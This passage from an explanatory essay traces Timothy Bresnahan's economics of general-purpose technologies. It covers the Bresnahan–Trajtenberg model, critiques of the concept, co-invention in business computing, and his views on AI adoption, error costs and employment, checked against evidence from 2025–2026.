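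Announcements matter because firms have to guess what the other side will do next. In a second version of the model, the maker and its users take turns to innovate, and each side gives future profits a weight δ between 0 and 1. Using results from Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole's theory of oligopoly, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg showed that when δ = 0, innovation settles at the same levels as in the one-round model. A higher δ leads to more innovation at each step and in the end. They interpreted a low δ as poor foresight, since a firm that cannot predict the other side's progress has to act as if there will be none. They admitted that this was a shortcut and that a full treatment would model the uncertainty.

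In 1991, for example, computer makers knew that Intel planned to release its next processor, then called the 586, in late 1992, with at least twice the performance of the 486. They could do some of their design work before the release, but not the parts that required testing the chip. The more Intel disclosed, the more they could do early, and the faster both they and Intel could advance.

*Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* (Bresnahan 2012) considers a harder case, in which the inventor does not know that complementary inventions are possible. An inventor's expected reward from a future combination is its value, times the inventor's share, times the probability the inventor assigns to it. If that probability is close to zero, a larger share adds almost nothing, and Bresnahan compared offering one to "pushing on a rope". Broad patents for first inventors can then do harm, because they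 take money from later inventors who can see what the combination is worth.

In this work, Bresnahan also described cases in which several industries first solve their own problems separately, and someone later notices the common element and turns it into a product for all of them. The general technology therefore does not always come before its applications, although the 1992 model can give the impression that it does.

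### From the model to economic growth

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg acknowledged that their model was far from a theory of growth. It is a partial equilibrium model, covering the technology and its users but not the rest of the economy. They added up the extra profits from each round of innovation and argued that, once a technology has spread widely enough, these should show up as growth. They also assumed that an application sector's profits rise and fall with its benefits to society. The version of the model in which innovators take turns leaves out the technology's gradual spread from one sector to another. Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg later built the idea into a full growth model. In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, they extended it to sectors that adopt at different times and found that each adoption sets off a two-phase cycle before a spell of sustained growth.

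The 1992 paper does contain an equation that economists could in principle test:

productivity growth = a + b₁R + b₂S + b₃(R × S)

R is research spending by the maker of the general-purpose technology, and S is research spending by all the application sectors. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected b₁ to be much larger than b₂, because better quality benefits every user. They expected b₃, which measures complementarity, to be positive and highest early in a technology's era. A fall in b₃ would indicate that the technology was losing its ability to drive growth. If they were right, growth depends on both the total amount of research and how an economy divides it between the two sides. They did not estimate the equation, and warned that it would be hard to identify all the application sectors and find data on their research.

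### Disputes over the concept

The economists Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey want to keep the concept of a general-purpose technology, but they offer the most developed critique of its definition. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, they object to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's idea that each such technology performs one generic function. For the steam engine, that function was supposedly rotary motion. But early steam engines produced back-and-forth motion, and their main function could equally be described as providing power anywhere, not just beside a river. Many ordinary technologies also have a generic function.

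Bekar and colleagues propose six characteristics instead. A general-purpose technology develops together with the technologies that support it, makes many further inventions possible, and helps to transform the economy and society. It also has no close substitutes, has uses across most of the economy, and starts out crude. They leave productivity effects out of the definition so that economists can investigate them instead of assuming them. Under their definition, the three-masted sailing ship and the laser both qualify. The ship opened up global trade, while the laser fitted so easily into existing industries that it caused no visible economy-wide disruption.

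The objection to generic functions barely affects the 1992 model, because the mathematics requires only that application sectors buy the technology, can profit from their own research, and gain when the technology's quality improves. But Bresnahan and Trajtenberg wanted to explain whole eras of growth, and a definition broad enough to include the laser cannot do that without also explaining why electricity changed so much more.

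Other economists have questioned whether even electricity qualifies. In 2004 Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas examined patents from the 1920s and found that electrical inventions received fewer citations in later patents than inventions in other fields did, and that those citations came from a narrower range of technologies. They concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions. Bekar and colleagues answer that patents are a poor record of what electricity made possible. Inventors of household appliances seldom cited electricity as a precondition, factory owners left many elements of their new layouts unpatented, and the study omitted computers and communications. Petralia (2018) considers the patent evidence inconclusive, because it could mean either that no technology meets the theory's criteria or that the measures are wrong.

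Productivity data are a more serious challenge. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared the spread of electric power in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They found no general boost to productivity, and the gains varied widely between countries and industries. Bekar and colleagues reply that only some later models predict a surge. Only those models predict when it should come, but Bresnahan and Trajtenberg did expect "generalized productivity gains" as a technology spread. A better defense is that in their theory the gains depend on what users invent, which could differ between countries. Without evidence about those inventions, though, this defense could explain away any disappointing result. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) offers a little support from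 Sweden, where electrification clearly raised energy productivity in industries that put electricity to several uses, although energy productivity is a narrower measure than the one in dispute.

Bekar and colleagues also argue more broadly that evidence can prove a technology is general-purpose but can hardly ever disprove it. They compare the question to whether angels exist, since finding one would prove that they do, but failing to find one would not prove that they don't. The comparison works for some of their criteria, such as whether a technology has enabled many inventions, because there may always be more to discover. But they also require that a technology have no close substitutes, and a single good substitute would rule it out. They use this requirement to exclude the felt-tip pen, which the historian Alexander Field had offered as an example of a general-purpose invention of little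 economic importance.

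## How businesses put computers and AI to use

Bresnahan spent much of the 1990s gathering evidence on what businesses invented to make use of computers, because the gains from a general-purpose technology may depend on its users' inventions. He and Shane Greenstein used the term "co-invention" for the new products, processes and ways of organizing work that users must develop before they benefit from a technology. For example, a bank that buys a computer still has to write software, reorganize its accounts and change its tellers' jobs before customers can use a cash machine.

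Bresnahan and his graduate students interviewed middle managers at 80 large companies, mostly in Northern California. He estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of computer use in large organizations involved radical change, according to Stanford University News Service (1996). Procter & Gamble, one of the exceptions, built shipping and inventory systems to meet the delivery terms of Wal-Mart, which docked suppliers $50,000 the second time a shipment arrived in the wrong half day. Bresnahan thought investments like this probably returned 30 percent or more.

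Small improvements were much more common. At Texaco, an employee who paid the company's electric bills bought a personal computer and built a database that replaced a fax machine, a telephone and a clerk. Managers told the interviewers that they had read about better ways to use computers but could not see how to apply them in their own companies.

### Why mainframes lasted

In the 1980s, large organizations ran their payrolls, accounts and reservation systems on mainframes, powerful central computers that employees used through terminals on their desks. Client/server computing was an alternative in which personal computers would handle the display and simple analysis, while networked servers would store the data and process transactions. Technologists expected this to combine the power of a mainframe with the ease of use of a personal computer, and they predicted a quick switch.

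In *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996), Bresnahan and Greenstein followed 12,545 sites that had a mainframe in 1989, close to 60 percent of all mainframe users in the United States. By the end of 1994, about 60 percent of the sites had added smaller machines that could act as servers (42 percent under a stricter definition of a server). Only 15 percent had removed their last mainframe, and total mainframe capacity was still growing.

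Several theories could explain the delay, and each predicted that different sites would hold back.

| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complex sites have the most to gain | Complex sites switch first | They switched last |
| Servers suit small users | Small sites switch first | Size made no clear difference |
| Mainframe makers lock customers in | Sites with close ties to them start and finish late | They started late, but there was little sign that they finished late |
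| Computer departments resist change | Sites with much in-house software start and finish late | Only complex ones started late, and they did not finish late |
| Co-invention is costly | Complex sites switch last | They did |

Bresnahan and Greenstein judged complexity by the software at each site, using surveys that listed about thirty important programs for each. Scientific calculation was the simplest, because a few engineers can move a simulation to a new machine without changing anybody else's job. An airline that replaces its reservation system has to change how its whole sales staff works. Scientific sites switched soonest. The expected wait before starting was more than 25 percent longer at sites that ran standard business programs or had written many complex programs of their own. Oil and gas companies, chemical makers and electronics firms moved early, while banks, insurers and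 state and local governments moved late, although Bresnahan and Greenstein thought the late movers had the most to gain in the long run.

Their finding on lock-in is relevant to antitrust. Programs from IBM and other mainframe makers did not keep customers on the old machines permanently, partly because those companies rewrote their main programs for the new ones. Smaller software firms often found their niche markets did not justify a rewrite, and their customers were the slowest to give up mainframes. In the Microsoft case, other companies' programs also protected Windows, but the software market there was large and was the main obstacle to a rival.

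Bresnahan and Greenstein did not measure co-invention directly. A bank might have waited because it needed to redesign its work, or because early servers were too unreliable to trust with its accounts, which is a problem for sellers to solve. The order in which sites switched fits both explanations. Few sites had finished switching by 1994, so the evidence on finishing is weaker than the evidence on starting. But the time between adding servers and cutting mainframe capacity shrank over the period, so switching became easier as tools improved and programmers gained experience.

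### Computers, organization and skill

If companies have to reorganize to benefit from computers, then firms with more computers should also tend to have more new ways of working and more skilled employees. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) tested this with firm-level data in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*. They also tested whether the combination was associated with higher output than the separate parts would predict. This second test works like the R × S term in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's growth equation. A positive interaction means that computers are associated with a larger rise in output at firms that have also reorganized.

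Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that information technology, reorganized workplaces, and new products and services complemented one another, and that firms that adopted all three tended to employ more skilled workers. An earlier version of their study, *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (1999), described the new workplaces as ones where line workers had broader responsibilities, teams managed themselves, and managers delegated more decisions. The managers surveyed believed that computers gave their workers more freedom and required them to have more skill.

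These correlations between firms cannot show that computers caused the changes. A well-run company might buy computers, hire graduates and delegate decisions for separate reasons, and be more productive because it is well run. Companies with skilled employees might also buy more computers because their staff can use them. To separate these explanations, economists would need something that pushed some firms to computerize for reasons unrelated to how well they were managed. The results also do not show what would happen if every firm did the same, since hiring skilled workers away from another firm does not increase the number of skilled workers in the economy.

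### Small improvements and rare successes

Bresnahan returned to co-invention in *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation* (2025), a study of the web and smartphones with his regular co-authors Greenstein and Yin. The paper divides co-invention into two kinds. Incremental co-invention improves an existing business cheaply and with little risk, as when a newspaper builds an app. Novel co-invention creates a new product or service. It is expensive and usually fails, but can pay off enormously. Greenstein writes in *Private Returns on Technology Adoption*, on Digitopoly, that Netflix took more than seven years to develop a reliable way to stream video to large numbers of customers.

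Incremental gains should be roughly proportional to a firm's existing business. To test this, the economists compared the audiences of more than 2,000 radio stations in 1993 with their online audiences in 2013. As expected, stations that were larger in 1993 had more online listeners. The prediction fits newspapers less well. Among about 100 newspapers, the larger ones gained more than their proportionate share of online readers.

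They then classified 2,400 leading websites and apps from 2013. Incremental co-invention accounted for about 6 percent of the value they could observe. Even if all the value created by small firms outside the sample were incremental, the share would be under 18 percent. Retail and four related media and entertainment industries produced 97 percent of the value from novel co-invention, with targeted advertising the largest source. Health care and most of manufacturing were absent.

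The sample includes only successful products, so it shows where the value ended up but not whether attempts at novel co-invention were profitable on average. The figures also cover only what firms earned, and a hospital website that saves patients hours of waiting may bring the hospital little money. A program that cuts waste inside a factory would not appear in the sample, which is limited to leading consumer products. Greenstein suggested that the same division could be used to track AI projects, but the study contains no data on AI.

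### Bresnahan's view of AI

Bresnahan published his views on AI between 2021 and 2024 and does not appear to have commented on it publicly since. In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021), a book chapter, he examined the two kinds of AI already in large-scale use: systems that match consumers with products, and user interfaces. These were central to businesses with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, but he argued that they did not take over individual tasks from workers. Facebook, for instance, had no employees picking an advertisement for each user before software did.

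Bresnahan expected AI to change the demand for labor through system-level substitution, in which one whole system of production replaces another that uses less capital. For example, an online retailer can take business from a store even if none of its machines does exactly what a sales clerk did. Customers may switch because the new service is better as well as cheaper. He expected this to happen slowly and to leave production with less labor overall but more skilled labor, as earlier information technology had, and he saw no good reason to think AI would be different.

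In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, Bresnahan (2024) argued that AI would need further innovations to become a general-purpose technology across many commercial sectors. He argued that growth would boom if the rest of the economy could match the early applications. But those applications had succeeded where businesses didn't need a digital transformation, meaning a redesign around data and software, and every path he could see to wider use included one. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, questioned whether AI should be classed as a general-purpose technology and proposed treating it as a large technical system instead.

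On a panel in Aspen in August 2024, transcribed as Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Bresnahan called AI use in the United States "extremely deep and extremely narrow". He said AI was revolutionizing science, which he thought would raise productivity in a couple of decades, and that a couple of dozen companies had stunning commercial applications. He said about 6 percent of American companies had an AI application that management had heard of, and that at the other 94 percent somebody was experimenting with a language model and finding it useful.

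Bresnahan said that AI had so far been basically a continuation of the computer and communications revolution, because the companies that used it well had already gone digital. This is consistent with his article. A company like Google could adopt AI without a digital transformation because it had been digital from the start, but a hospital or a manufacturer might not have that advantage.

He thought easier access could help AI spread. Personal computers were moderately valuable when people used them for individual work. They became much more valuable in the 1990s, when graphical interfaces let almost anyone use a company's larger systems. Language models might likewise let almost anyone use today's data systems. Cloud services and ordinary business software could bring AI to companies without large technical staffs. Carol Corrado, an economist on the panel, said the expense of collecting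 data was another obstacle. A company can copy a competitor's software almost for free, but it has to collect its own data.

Bresnahan said he saw only positive effects of AI on jobs. He was thinking of the many Americans who did badly in high school but could take responsibility for the results of their work. Employers underuse and underpay these people. In his view, if AI gave them access to expertise, it would improve both growth and the distribution of income. Corrado and two other panelists expected the pressure to fall more on highly paid workers, such as diagnosticians and accountants.

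### Errors and what they cost

At Aspen, Bresnahan also explained why AI had spread so unevenly. He said that all AI since about 2010 is statistical, so it will sometimes be wrong, and that its most valuable early uses were ones where mistakes hardly mattered. If Amazon shows a shopper four products and three are useless, the shopper ignores those three.

Whether an AI system is worth using depends partly on the cost of its mistakes. Suppose a hypothetical system is right 95 percent of the time and earns $1 whenever it is right. If each error costs 10 cents, the system earns about 94 cents per use. If each error costs $100, it loses about $4 per use. If the company catches nine out of ten of those $100 errors before they do harm, the system earns 45 cents per use, minus the cost of catching them. The company can therefore make AI worthwhile by changing the work around it, as well as by using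 a more accurate system.

Bresnahan regarded finding such changes as real invention, and doubted whether enough of it would happen in the 2020s. Corrado gave two examples. Some customer-service systems answer from product manuals and pass the customer to a human expert when they find no answer. At Siemens, software that monitored factory machines at first only advised workers when to adjust a dial. The company compared the advice with what the workers did, and let the software adjust the dial itself once its advice had proved right 99.9 percent of the time. Corrado said this took years for a single dial, and Bresnahan thought it would take decades across the economy.

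Errors are easiest to contain where a computer can check the work. If an AI system writes a mathematical proof, or a proof that software is secure, in a language designed for checking, a separate program can test each step and reject a faulty proof. A mistake by the AI then wastes only time and computing power. This works because mathematicians and programmers can state exactly what counts as correct. Doctors making diagnoses and managers choosing whom to hire have no such definition, so businesses that use AI for those decisions need other ways to catch its mistakes.

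Bresnahan said it was "perfectly useless" to argue over whether AI was "infinitely good or infinitely bad". He contrasted this debate with bias in hiring software, which the panel had discussed and which he considered a real problem. He also opposed taxing automation, because the tax authorities would have to define it. When an investor asked about AI creating new winners and losers among startups, he drew on his time as an antitrust enforcer and said the technology should spread widely and that market problems could be dealt with as they arose. He was talking about competition, not taking a general position on AI safety.

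### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

AI use has grown since Bresnahan spoke, but his 6 percent is a poor baseline for comparison with later surveys. He counted only applications known to management and left out employees' own experiments, which a business might well report as AI use in a survey. He also linked his figure to research on Census data by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, who used a survey from 2018, so the figure was probably out of date when he quoted it.

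Newer evidence still supports his description of AI use as narrow. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. That could be because companies are still working out how to reorganize, or because AI is not very useful to them.

Economists disagree about whether AI has begun to raise national productivity. Carollo and colleagues think its effect has been small and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Brynjolfsson, Bresnahan's co-author on the 2002 study, was more optimistic. According to Fortune (2026), he saw the 2025 figures as a productivity revival due partly to AI. The same article quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who noted that output in information and communication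 technology had risen while employment fell. Bresnahan would expect gains to appear first in that industry, so its figures are weaker evidence about the rest of the economy.

Whether AI already counts as a general-purpose technology depends partly on the test. Carollo and colleagues think it appears to have all three of the usual properties, and they count coding assistants among the innovations it has prompted. In 2024 Bresnahan set a stricter test, which requires valuable applications across many commercial sectors, and AI could take years longer to meet it. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) consider whether generative AI could keep raising productivity over a long period.

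The evidence on jobs is less favorable to Bresnahan. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025) that demand fell for workers whose tasks were more exposed to AI. Total employment changed little, because firms that used AI became more productive and hired more people, and workers could move to tasks AI did not affect. The small overall effect fits his expectations, but the fall in demand for exposed work suggests that task-level substitution matters more than he allowed in 2021.

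In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that AI had caused no widespread displacement, but that an employment gap between young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI had widened to 19 percent. Other differences between those jobs could explain some of the gap, but it is still hard to reconcile with Bresnahan's statement that he saw only positive effects.
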